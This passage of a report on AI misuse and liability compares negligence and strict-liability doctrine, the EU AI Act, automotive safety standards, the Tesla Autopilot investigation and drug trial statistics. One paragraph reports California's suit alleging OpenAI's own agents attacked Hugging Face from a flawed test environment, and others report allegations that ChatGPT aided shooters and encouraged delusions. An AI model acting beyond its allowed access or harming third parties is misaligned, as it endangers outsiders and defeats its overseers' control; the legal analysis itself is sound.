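| 1 in 1,000,000 | $5,000 | No |

The result depends on whether the probability is above or below 1 in 2,500. A car maker can estimate the chance of a rear-end collision from millions of past crashes, but an AI developer has no such record for an attack that has never happened. One competent expert could put the odds at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in a million. The other quantities are uncertain too. For example, the burden B includes the help that honest water engineers lose when the filter blocks them by mistake.

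An unknown probability makes it harder to decide whether to buy the filter, but it can justify paying for a test. Suppose the developer thinks odds of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 are equally likely. The average expected loss is then $2.75 million, so it should buy the filter for $2 million. If a perfect test identified the correct figure, the developer would buy the filter only in the worse case and otherwise accept a $500,000 expected loss. Its average cost would fall to $1.25 million, so the test would be worth up to $750,000. Real tests are imperfect, so they are worth less. The calculation also assumes that the developer can say how likely each figure is, which people who describe AI risk as Knightian uncertainty deny.

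Juries seldom do this arithmetic. They decide what a careful company would have done, often after seeing evidence of the industry's customs and the company's own documents.

In *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024), legal scholar Noam Kolt argues that markets and regulators both neglect rare, extreme AI harms. Companies do not pay for harm spread across a whole society, and the regulatory proposals he examined dealt mainly with immediate problems. He wants regulators to prepare for extreme events, as governments should for pandemics. The Hand formula is partly consistent with his view, since a large enough loss (L) can justify a precaution against something very unlikely. But if L has no upper limit, the formula can justify any precaution against any imaginable disaster. Lawmakers who follow Kolt's advice therefore still need some evidence that a danger is real before they require companies to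 spend heavily on preventing it.

### Who has a reason to look?

Most of that evidence has to come from developers, and the threat of a lawsuit can discourage them from collecting it. Rane argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that ordinary people cannot predict harmful AI behaviour by instinct, because models often fail in ways no human would. Developers could learn to predict more of it with enough time and resources, but they currently have the least incentive to try. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote earlier, about red teaming, that a company might prefer not to find out what its model could do.

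Rane proposes that regulators require tests before release and make developers publish the results. Courts would presume that AI behaviour is less predictable than human behaviour, and developers could rebut this with published analyses and independent tests. Responsibility would then depend on how each party acted given what it knew or should have known. Much of the argument concerns AI systems that behave unexpectedly on their own, such as a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian. It applies less directly to misuse, where developers have to foresee human conduct that is often familiar. A developer can expect criminals to try fraud without understanding neural networks, but it needs tests to find out how much its model would help them.

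The Restatement partly resolves the paradox by holding sellers to what reasonable testing would have shown. But a plaintiff then has to prove what a test the company never ran would have found, which is hard when only the company had the model at the time.

Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), offers a qualified defence of negligence as the main form of liability for foundation models. Earlier scholars mostly wrote about narrow systems such as self-driving cars and preferred other rules. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence suits models with many uses because a court can adapt the idea of reasonable care to each use. Product liability fits some cases poorly, such as when a company uses a model only internally or fails to protect the model's weights from theft.

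He would change negligence law in two ways. Developers would owe compensation for some purely economic or emotional injuries when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. And if a model did something closely analogous to a crime, or was clearly less safe than people legitimately expect, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. This would help victims of a malfunctioning agent more than people injured by a criminal who used a model that followed instructions.

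Yet Ramakrishnan does not think any liability rule is enough on its own. Fear of being sued gives developers a reason not to investigate or disclose poorly understood risks, even though society relies on them to discover those risks. He calls liability without prior regulation "in certain respects perverse" and wants government bodies or neutral experts to have the power to check that developers are investigating properly.

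### The European definition

The EU's AI Act imposes a roughly similar duty, though for a different set of products. Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse in terms of foreseeable human behaviour and interaction with other systems, including other AI systems, and does not distinguish careless users from malicious ones.

The phrase "reasonably foreseeable misuse" matters mainly in the rules for high-risk systems, such as those employers use to screen job applicants. Article 9 will require providers of these systems to estimate and evaluate the risks of intended use and of such misuse. If a recruiter might plausibly use an application-sorting tool to decide whom to dismiss, its provider should consider that in advance. Providers must also describe known and foreseeable risks of misuse in their instructions.

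Article 3(13) refers to AI systems, so it does not by itself impose duties on the developer of a general-purpose model. The Act regulates the most capable models through a separate concept, systemic risk, which covers "actual or reasonably foreseeable" negative effects on, for example, public health and security. The developer of such a model must therefore also consider foreseeable harm, but on a much larger scale than the harm from a recruiter's mistake.

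### Liability without fault

If carelessness is so difficult to prove, lawmakers could stop requiring proof of it. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its activity causes even if it was careful. American courts already apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting with explosives. Renee Henson has defended strict liability for catastrophic harm from AI, and Gabriel Weil, another legal scholar, has defended it for advanced AI more broadly. Weil would add punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a company risked a disaster too large for it to pay for.

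The main attraction of strict liability is that nobody has to work out what the developer should have known. A company that must pay for harm whether or not it looked for the danger has less reason to avoid looking. It also has a reason to find precautions that no judge or jury would have thought of, and to release fewer risky models if no precaution works.

Foreseeability still matters, however. Under the newest Restatement, an activity is abnormally dangerous only if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk even when everyone takes reasonable care, and only if it is not in common use. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, so a court might well refuse to extend the rule to chatbots without new legislation.

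The EU has gone further for ordinary products. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and an injured person does not have to prove fault. The product must still be defective, which depends partly on its reasonably foreseeable use. Mondaq's *AI Product Liability* predicts that the directive, together with new American state laws, will make product liability a main way to sue over AI.

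Ramakrishnan objects to strict liability because developers receive only part of the benefit their models create. Suppose a model is worth $10 billion a year to society, its developer earns $1 billion of that, and criminals use it to cause $2 billion of harm. Society is still $8 billion better off. But a developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose $1 billion a year and would probably withdraw the model. Under negligence, it would pay only for harm that reasonable precautions would have prevented. Supporters of strict liability can answer that the developer could charge more, but this doesn't work for a company that gives its model away.

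Bankruptcy weakens both rules. A company worth $10 billion cannot pay for $500 billion of damage, so the threat of being sued will not make it take the largest risks seriously enough. Compulsory insurance might help with moderate disasters, although insurers wouldn't know the probabilities either.

Causation may be the hardest problem in misuse cases. Under strict liability, a victim doesn't have to prove that the developer was careless, but a court still has to decide whether the model caused the harm. If help as minor as correcting a hacker's English counted as a cause, developers would be liable for a large share of ordinary crime. If only help that the criminal could not have found elsewhere counted, victims would need evidence of how much risk the model added beyond other sources, which they often lack now.

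### What plaintiffs allege and what judges have decided

Few judges have ruled on these questions for chatbots. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let claims of defective design and failure to warn go ahead in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a 14-year-old who died by suicide. The parties settled before the court reached the merits, and lawyers disagree about what the ruling meant. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* treats whether the chatbot was a product as still an open question, while The National Law Review says the judge decided that it was one for claims about its design.

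A social media ruling may also influence the AI cases. In June 2026, a California trial judge upheld a jury's verdict against Meta and YouTube for harm to a child. The judge distinguished the design of the platforms from the content on them, according to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* (2026). Plaintiffs suing AI companies hope to use the same distinction to avoid free-speech defences. Meta said it expected to win on appeal.

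At least a dozen suits against OpenAI are proceeding together in San Francisco. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) shows that five of the eight suits described in the original motion are wrongful-death claims. Many of the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT encouraged a vulnerable user's delusions or suicidal thoughts, which differs from alleging that it helped a criminal.

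The suits over the shooting at Florida State University (FSU) are closer to misuse. A gunman killed two people there in April 2025. In *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation*, the widow of one victim, Tiru Chabba, claims that ChatGPT told the accused man, Phoenix Ikner, how to operate weapons and when the campus was busiest. Her complaint calls this an "obvious and foreseeable risk" (Gold, 2026, *ChatGPT encouraged FSU shooter, victim's family alleges in new lawsuit*). She also alleges that the conversations would have led "any thinking human" to conclude that he was planning an attack (WUSF, 2026, *Family of FSU shooting victim sues OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT role*). These allegations are separate because OpenAI could have expected that some user would plan a shooting without being able to tell that this user was doing so.

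Brown (2026) argues in *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* that the conversations look damning only in hindsight. Students also ask when a building is busy, and hunters ask how guns work. Ikner talked to ChatGPT about homework, exercise and dating too, and may have spread the relevant questions over many sessions. This is a good objection to treating any single answer as careless, but a weaker one to the claim that OpenAI should have built a system to spot the pattern. However, such a system would also flag many innocent people.

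OpenAI has argued in court that it could not have known what the FSU gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In October it added that it is not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and by 25 November OpenAI had asked the judge to dismiss the amended claims too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

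California's suit of 16 November against OpenAI concerns the company's own agents, so it tests whether a malfunction was foreseeable, not misuse by customers. The Attorney General's office calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" because, it says, OpenAI chose to use a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The state alleges public nuisance and violations of its Unfair Competition Law, and seeks $2,500 for each violation of that law (Engadget, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, 2026). If the state wins, the result will do more to establish how carefully a developer must contain its models than what it must expect from customers.

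Florida had already sued in June on ten counts, including negligence, strict liability and public nuisance (PPC Land, 2026, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*). In September its Attorney General asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models until it added safety measures (Kveglis, 2026, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*). Eight more states sued on 14 October over harm to children and other vulnerable users (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*).

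The strongest allegations that OpenAI foresaw misuse involve users it had already noticed. *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) reproduces a California complaint in which a woman says the company's automated system flagged her former boyfriend for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and closed his account. An employee allegedly restored it the next day. She reported him herself months later and says OpenAI promised to act but did nothing.

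In February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI has confirmed that it banned her account in June 2025 and that she later used a second one. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that a safety team recommended telling the police and that company leaders overruled it. OpenAI disputes part of their account of who made the decision and says her conversations did not meet its threshold of an imminent and credible risk. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised for not alerting the police. British Columbia's government has also sued, and Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* reports 37 earlier American suits over the shooting.

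If the plaintiffs can prove these facts, their argument will resemble *Tarasoff* more than *Larsen*. They would need to show only that OpenAI should have acted on what its staff had seen, not that it should have predicted a shooting before it released ChatGPT. So far the court has ruled only on secrecy. On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep most of the chat records sealed and ordered the parties to file versions with few redactions by 8 December, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026).

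## How do car makers assess risk and misuse?

Car makers have to work out what could go wrong while they can still change the design, whereas courts usually look back, after somebody gets hurt, at what a maker should have foreseen. Car makers can't list every fault, road and driver in advance, so they sort dangers into classes and spend more effort on the worse ones. Separate international standards cover systems that malfunction, systems that work as designed but still cause crashes, and deliberate attacks.

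### Rating a malfunction

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions in a car's electrical and electronic systems. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) first published it in 2011 and revised it in 2018. Engineers start the analysis by defining the item, meaning the system under study. One example is automatic emergency braking, which uses a camera and radar to spot an obstacle and brakes if the driver does not. The engineers write down what the system does, what it connects to and the conditions in which it should work.

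The engineers then consider how the item could malfunction. It might brake too late, too weakly or when nothing is in the way. A malfunction combined with a driving situation makes a hazardous event, so braking for no reason in a car park is a separate event from doing so on a motorway. The engineers have to include situations in which people misuse the car in reasonably foreseeable ways. At this stage they ignore any safety mechanisms inside the item, because they are trying to find out how much protection it needs.

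They rate each hazardous event on three scales.

| Scale | What it measures | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | How badly people could be hurt | S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal) |
| Exposure | How often the car is in that situation | E0 (practically never) to E4 (more than 10% of driving time) |
| Controllability | Whether the driver or others could still avoid the harm | C0 (generally controllable) to C3 (fewer than 90% of drivers could) |

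The three ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A to D, with D the strictest. The standard sets out the combinations in a table, but adding the three digits gives the same result. A total of 10 means D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Events with a lower total, or a zero on any scale, need only ordinary quality management. The ratings for emergency braking that activates without cause might look like this.

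| Hazardous event | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full braking at 120 km/h with a car close behind | S3 | E4 | C3 | ASIL D |
| A brief, limited touch of the brakes at 120 km/h | S2 | E4 | C2 | ASIL B |
| Full braking at 10 km/h in a car park | S1 | E3 | C2 | Quality management |

These ratings are illustrative, and competent engineers could disagree about them. If engineers counted only the time when another car is close behind, the exposure rating in the first row might fall to E3 and the level to C.

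For the first event, the team would write a safety goal, such as preventing hard braking at motorway speed when there is no obstacle. The goal has level D, which determines how rigorously the team must design and test the system. At level D, the usual target for random hardware faults is fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours of operation. If a million cars each drive 300 hours a year, this target still allows almost three dangerous failures a year, and these are part of the residual risk.

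Exposure, one of the three ratings, measures only how often the car is in a situation where a failure would matter. None of the three measures the probability that the system will fail, so engineers can decide how much care a danger deserves before they have any record of failures. The Hand formula in negligence law, by contrast, needs a probability from the start. Engineers can later estimate hardware failure rates by testing the parts. They can't reliably do the same for software mistakes, so the standard prescribes how carefully they must write and check the code.

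Controllability is the rating that depends most on human behaviour. The standard assumes a licensed driver who is fit to drive and obeys the law, but it also requires engineers to consider foreseeable misuse. If a steering assistant cuts out on a motorway, an attentive driver takes the wheel, which might justify C1 and, with S3 and E4, level B. A driver reaching for a phone on the floor can't react in time, so the same failure is rated C3 and the level rises to D.

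### When nothing has broken

A steering assistant can also contribute to a crash without malfunctioning. Its camera may not recognise a fire engine parked across the lane, or the driver may wrongly believe that the assistant can handle junctions. Under ISO 21448, published in 2022, engineers look for limits in what the system can perceive and do, and for reasonably foreseeable misuse. One way to find misuse is to go through the mistakes a driver might make, such as misreading a display, overestimating the system or pressing the wrong control.

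The standard excludes "feature abuse", meaning deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use. Glancing at a phone while the car steers is misuse, whereas hanging a weight on the steering wheel to fool the sensor that checks for hands is closer to abuse. A maker that knows this trick is common would still be unwise to ignore it.

Engineers divide driving scenarios in two ways, by whether they are hazardous and by whether anyone has identified them yet.

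| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | Test the scenario, then improve or restrict the system until the risk is acceptable | Search for it with varied simulations, long road tests and data from cars in use |
| Not hazardous | Confirm that the system still copes after each change | No harm results, but finding the scenario adds to the evidence |

The aim is to make both hazardous groups acceptably small. Engineers shrink the unknown group mostly by finding its scenarios, which then become known and can be corrected. The standard thus requires makers to look for missing scenarios, while allowing for the fact that no list is complete.

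Road testing finds hazardous scenarios slowly. Suppose one occurs at random, on average λ times an hour. The chance of meeting none in T hours is e^(−λT), so a maker that wants to be 95% confident that the rate is below λ has to drive about 3/λ hours without meeting one. For a rate of one in 10 million hours, that means 30 million hours, or about 34 years for 100 test cars running day and night. Makers therefore also use simulation and concentrate on conditions they already suspect are hazardous. ISO 21448 does not set an acceptable rate, so the maker has to choose and justify one.

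Poor visibility is one such suspect condition. US regulators are examining nine crashes in fog and similar conditions involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, which needs constant supervision. The cameras had not detected hazards, so the software did not quickly alert drivers to take over. The investigation could lead to a recall of 3.2 million cars, according to Associated Press' *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026). Tesla told regulators that newer software would have prevented three of the nine crashes.

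### Deliberate attackers

Car makers need a different method for assessing the risk from hackers, who look for a car's weakest point and change tactics when the maker fixes it. ISO/SAE 21434, which ISO and the engineering body SAE International published in 2021, sets out how to analyse such threats. Engineers list what an attacker might target, such as the messages that command the brakes, and work out how someone could tamper with each one. They rate the possible impact on safety, finances, the car's operation and privacy. Then they trace the routes an attacker could take and rate how feasible each one is, for example by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it would need. They combine impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5, and the maker decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk.

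Car makers assess attacks by how feasible they are, whereas risk assessments elsewhere use probability. Nobody has statistics on who will attack next year's model, but an expert can often say whether an attack needs an afternoon with a laptop or a year in a laboratory. An attack can become easier overnight if somebody publishes a tool for it. In 2015, two researchers remotely took control of a Jeep Cherokee on a motorway, and Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

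UN Regulation 155 made this kind of analysis a legal requirement in the EU and other places that apply the regulation. A maker first needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, showing that it has a working system for managing cybersecurity. It must then show that it has assessed and dealt with the risks to each type of vehicle, including the threats listed in the regulation's annex. It also has to watch for new attacks and report to the approval authority at least once a year. In the EU, the rules have applied to new types of vehicle since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024.

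### Who checks the maker's work

In Europe, a government approval authority or a testing body working for it examines a representative vehicle and the maker's documents. The maker can't sell that type of vehicle until the authority approves it. The authority also checks that the factory keeps building the vehicle as approved.

In the United States, car makers certify that their own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, does not approve vehicles before sale, but it tests some afterwards, investigates suspected defects and can order recalls. American law does not require makers to follow the ISO standards.

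The difference matters most for unusual designs. On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla had certified the cars itself. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit of the process and data behind that certification, including the extent to which Tesla had decided that certain standards did not apply (NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026)). European authorities would have had to settle such questions before approving the car.

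Approval in advance is not enough to deal with misuse, because an authority can only hold a maker to rules that exist. No federal standard specified how a driver-assistance system like Tesla's Autopilot should keep drivers attentive, so NHTSA relied on its power over defects, which covers any unreasonable safety risk, even if no standard addresses it.

### What makers must report

American car makers have several reporting duties, which are triggered by different events. The first two in the table come from federal regulations (49 CFR Parts 573 and 579). The others come from NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which covers crashes involving driving automation.

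| Report | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Defect notice | The maker determines that its vehicles have a safety-related defect | Five working days |
| Early-warning data | The end of each calendar quarter | 60 days |
| Serious crash with driver assistance or automated driving | A death, someone taken to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | Five calendar days after notice |
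| Automated-driving crash in which a vehicle is towed away | The tow-away | Five calendar days after notice |
| Less serious automated-driving crash | Damage likely to exceed $1,000, or any damage if the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | 15th of the next month |

Congress created the early-warning duty in the TREAD Act of 2000, after fatal rollovers of Ford Explorers with Firestone tyres. Larger car makers must list claims and notices of deaths and injuries, and count property-damage claims, complaints, warranty claims and reports from the field. They must send this data even if they don't suspect a defect. NHTSA can then look for patterns that no single complaint would reveal.

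The 2021 General Order requires companies to report individual crashes. It distinguishes driver assistance, where a person must supervise all the time, from automated driving, where the system does all the driving in at least some conditions. It covers crashes on public roads if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact, so a maker can't avoid reporting a crash because the system switched off just before it. Notice of a crash can be an unverified allegation from any source, including a press report or lawsuit. A company that reports late or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, up to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

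With the order's third amendment, which took effect on 16 June 2025, NHTSA dropped an earlier one-day deadline and stopped collecting reports of many minor crashes. In May 2026 it decided to keep this version unchanged and said it planned to make the order a permanent regulation (NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026)). It refused to add near misses because they would increase the burden on companies. The current burden looks modest, since NHTSA expects each report to take about two hours and the whole scheme about 19,200 hours a year across some 110 companies. Near misses would be far more numerous, but reporting them would also reveal hazards before anyone was hurt.

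NHTSA uses the crash data partly to judge whether makers are designing adequately for foreseeable misuse. It can't calculate crash rates from the reports, because companies don't have to say how many miles their cars drive. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* complained that the new version of the reporting program does little about companies that fail to report crashes. Outsiders also see less than NHTSA does, since a company may ask the agency to keep parts of a report confidential, including details in the crash description. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) raised this problem in November, when three more deadly crashes appeared in redacted federal records.

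### The Autopilot investigation

Autopilot combines traffic-aware cruise control with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The driver has to watch the road throughout and be ready to take over. In August 2021, NHTSA began investigating eleven incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles and Teslas using Autosteer. It widened the inquiry in June 2022 and eventually reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) sorts them as follows.

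| Finding | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver had time to respond to | 211 |
| The Tesla left the road after losing grip, for example in the wet | 145 |
| The Tesla left the road after the driver switched Autosteer off by accident | 111 |
| Excluded, for instance because data were missing or another driver was at fault | 489 |
| Total | 956 |

Of the 467 crashes left after the exclusions, 421 appeared in General Order reports or the press, while only 10 appeared in early-warning reports of deaths and injuries. The sources overlap, and early-warning reports were not meant to cover every crash, but NHTSA would have had much less information without the newer General Order.

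NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that all 13 fatal crashes among the 467 were in the first group, and that they killed 14 people. For 109 frontal crashes, investigators could measure how long before impact an attentive driver would have seen the hazard. That time was at least five seconds in 59 crashes, including 19 where it was ten seconds or more. Among 135 incidents with usable records, 82% of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before the collision.

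The drivers had nevertheless passed Tesla's own checks on whether they were engaged, so the checks were not measuring attention well enough. Investigators also compared Autopilot with other makers' systems and described Tesla as an outlier that checked drivers weakly and let Autopilot do a great deal. Autopilot resisted when drivers tried to steer and switched Autosteer off if they persisted, while the other systems tested let drivers steer and then resumed. The investigators thought the name "Autopilot" also encouraged people to trust the system too much.

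The evidence does not show that Autopilot crashed more often than human drivers or rival systems. Tesla mostly received automatic data about crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to police. Other makers often learned of crashes only from customers, so their totals were not comparable. NHTSA relied instead on how the crashes happened. This was enough to support a claim about Autopilot's design, because the same avoidable pattern kept recurring and other makers had designs that handled it better.

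NHTSA concluded that the mismatch between Autopilot's abilities and its checks on drivers "led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes". It found that such misuse apparently played a part in at least 13 fatal crashes. Earlier in the investigation, it had written that a maker can still be responsible when a driver is careless, because misuse "does not necessarily preclude a system defect" (The Drive's *Tesla Nearing Recall for Autopilot as Feds Escalate Investigation*). The reasoning resembles that of *Larsen v. General Motors*, which required makers to design for collisions they never intended.

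### The recall and its remedy

Tesla decided on a recall on 5 December 2023 and filed its defect notice five working days later, on 12 December. The recall covered 2,031,220 cars, nearly all the cars with Autosteer that Tesla had sold in the United States. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) stated that the company's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse" in certain circumstances, but also that Tesla did not agree with NHTSA's analysis and was acting to resolve the investigation. NHTSA later wrote that its findings aligned with Tesla's conclusion. That is true of the stated defect, but it omits Tesla's objection.

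The remedy was a software update sent over the internet. It made the warnings more prominent, simplified how drivers turned Autosteer on and off, and added checks when they used it outside the controlled-access highways Tesla had designed it for. Drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention would eventually lose use of the feature. By January 2026 the update had reached 2,007,492 of the cars (NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026)), almost 99% of those recalled. Few recalls that require a visit to a garage could match that rate.

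NHTSA closed its main investigation on 25 April 2024 and opened another the same day into whether Tesla's update worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes after the update and cites concerns from the agency's own early tests. The crash count alone is weak evidence about the remedy, because without mileage it can't show whether crashes had become rarer. Owners also had to opt in to part of the remedy, and drivers could easily reverse it. This is an odd way to deal with inattention, since the drivers who most need the stricter setting may be the least likely to choose it. NHTSA also wanted to know why the recall did not include other updates Tesla had released that seemed to address the same problem.

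### The Benavides verdict

The most important court case concerns a crash that happened before the investigation began. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. It killed Naibel Benavides, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend. Both were bystanders who, unlike a Tesla owner, had never agreed to any warning in the manual.

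Tesla blamed McGee, but in June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom let the main claims go to trial. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains that a jury could find the design defective because drivers could turn Autopilot on where it was not designed to work, such as the two-lane street where McGee crashed. The plaintiffs' expert also criticised how Autopilot monitored drivers. On this theory, Tesla had to expect that some drivers would stop paying attention, including on roads Autopilot was not designed for, but it did not have to predict a dropped phone.

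On 1 August 2025, the jury found Tesla partly responsible. It was the first American verdict to hold the company liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot's operation, according to WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla*, a commentary by a law firm that defends companies. The jury assigned Tesla 33% of the blame, according to the Chinese technology outlet 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), which cites Electrek. It ordered Tesla to pay $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict.

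Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and several groups filed briefs supporting it in July. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) stresses that the jury blamed the driver most. That may be a reason to reduce the punishment, but a jury can divide responsibility because more than one party may be at fault. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, or about $129 million.

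Business groups object more generally that the verdict would create a duty to adopt features that are not standard in the industry (U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026)). If juries could demand any safeguard that an expert can imagine, makers would struggle to know when they had done enough. But NHTSA found that other makers had stronger safeguards than Tesla, although it made this comparison after the 2019 crash. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replied in September that liability encourages companies to make safer products (Curley (2026), in *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*).

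The victims' side argues that the jury heard enough evidence to find that Autopilot's marketing had misled McGee about the system's safety. On 9 November 2026, Tesla was still asking the court to vacate the verdict, arguing that McGee's recklessness caused the crash, rather than a defect (Curley (2026), in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). A reversal would not undo the recall, because NHTSA based its finding on hundreds of crashes and did not have to decide who should pay for any of them.

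## How do drug makers assess risk and abuse?

A car maker can sell a new model in the United States without asking the regulator first, but a drug maker needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA approves each drug for a stated use, such as lowering blood pressure in adults, based on evidence the maker has to supply. Some people have proposed licensing AI models in the same way, but an approved drug has a much narrower official purpose than a general-purpose AI model. Doctors also prescribe drugs for unapproved uses, and some people take them to get high, so makers and regulators have had to find ways to deal with both.

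### From the laboratory to approval

A drug maker first tests a compound in cells and usually in animals to learn what it does in the body and which doses are poisonous. It sends the results to the FDA with a plan for human trials, which it may start 30 days later unless the agency objects. The trials generally have three phases, which *Phases of an investigation*, in the online federal regulations (eCFR), describes as follows.

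| Phase | What the researchers want to know | Usual number of people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | How the body handles the drug, and which side effects appear as the dose rises | 20 to 80 |
| 2 | Whether it works in patients with the disease, and what its common short-term side effects are | Up to several hundred |
| 3 | Whether the benefits outweigh the risks, and what the label should tell doctors | Several hundred to several thousand |

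In later phases, researchers usually assign patients at random to the drug or to a comparison, such as a placebo. If one group then has more strokes than the other, and the difference is too large to be chance, the drug probably caused the difference.

FDA's reviewers ask whether the drug works for the stated use and whether its benefits outweigh its risks for those patients. They might accept heart damage as a side effect of a drug for a deadly cancer but not of a headache pill. Their decision depends on how well the trials measured the risks. In its *Guidance for Industry* on risk assessment before marketing, FDA asks makers to study enough patients and assess them properly. But FDA acknowledges in a presentation that makers typically choose a trial's size to demonstrate the drug's main benefits, not to evaluate its risks.

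### The rule of three

Suppose a drug harms each patient with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n patients all escape the harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with seeing no cases, set this chance at 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if no case of a harm appears among n patients, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who claim their operations have no complications, and advises using it when there are more than 30 patients. Car makers can use the same arithmetic to work out how many hours of road testing they need.

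If no cases of a harm appear among 3,000 trial patients, the upper limit on its rate is 1 in 1,000. At that rate, the drug could harm 10,000 people if 10 million later took it.

| True rate of the harm | Chance that 3,000 patients include no case | Expected cases among 10 million users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Practically zero | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 1,000 |
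| 1 in 100,000 | 97% | 100 |

To bring the limit down to 1 in 10,000, the maker would need 30,000 patients, and even then a single death might be a coincidence. Harms that develop slowly are even harder to rule out. Under an international guideline from 1994, makers of drugs for long-term use in conditions that are not life-threatening should follow at least 100 patients for a year. If none of them suffers a particular harm, the maker can only conclude that the harm probably affects fewer than 3% of patients in the first year.

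The rule also assumes that the trial patients resemble the people who will later use the drug. Trial staff give patients the right dose, check on them and often exclude people with a history of addiction. A larger trial would improve the estimate of the side effects of taking a tablet as directed, but it would reveal very little about people who crush and snort it.

### Testing a drug for abuse

Drug regulators use "abuse" to mean taking a drug for its psychological effect. The FDA uses "misuse" only for taking a drug for a medical reason but in the wrong way, such as doubling the dose of a painkiller. Both count as misuse in the broader sense used for ladders and AI models.

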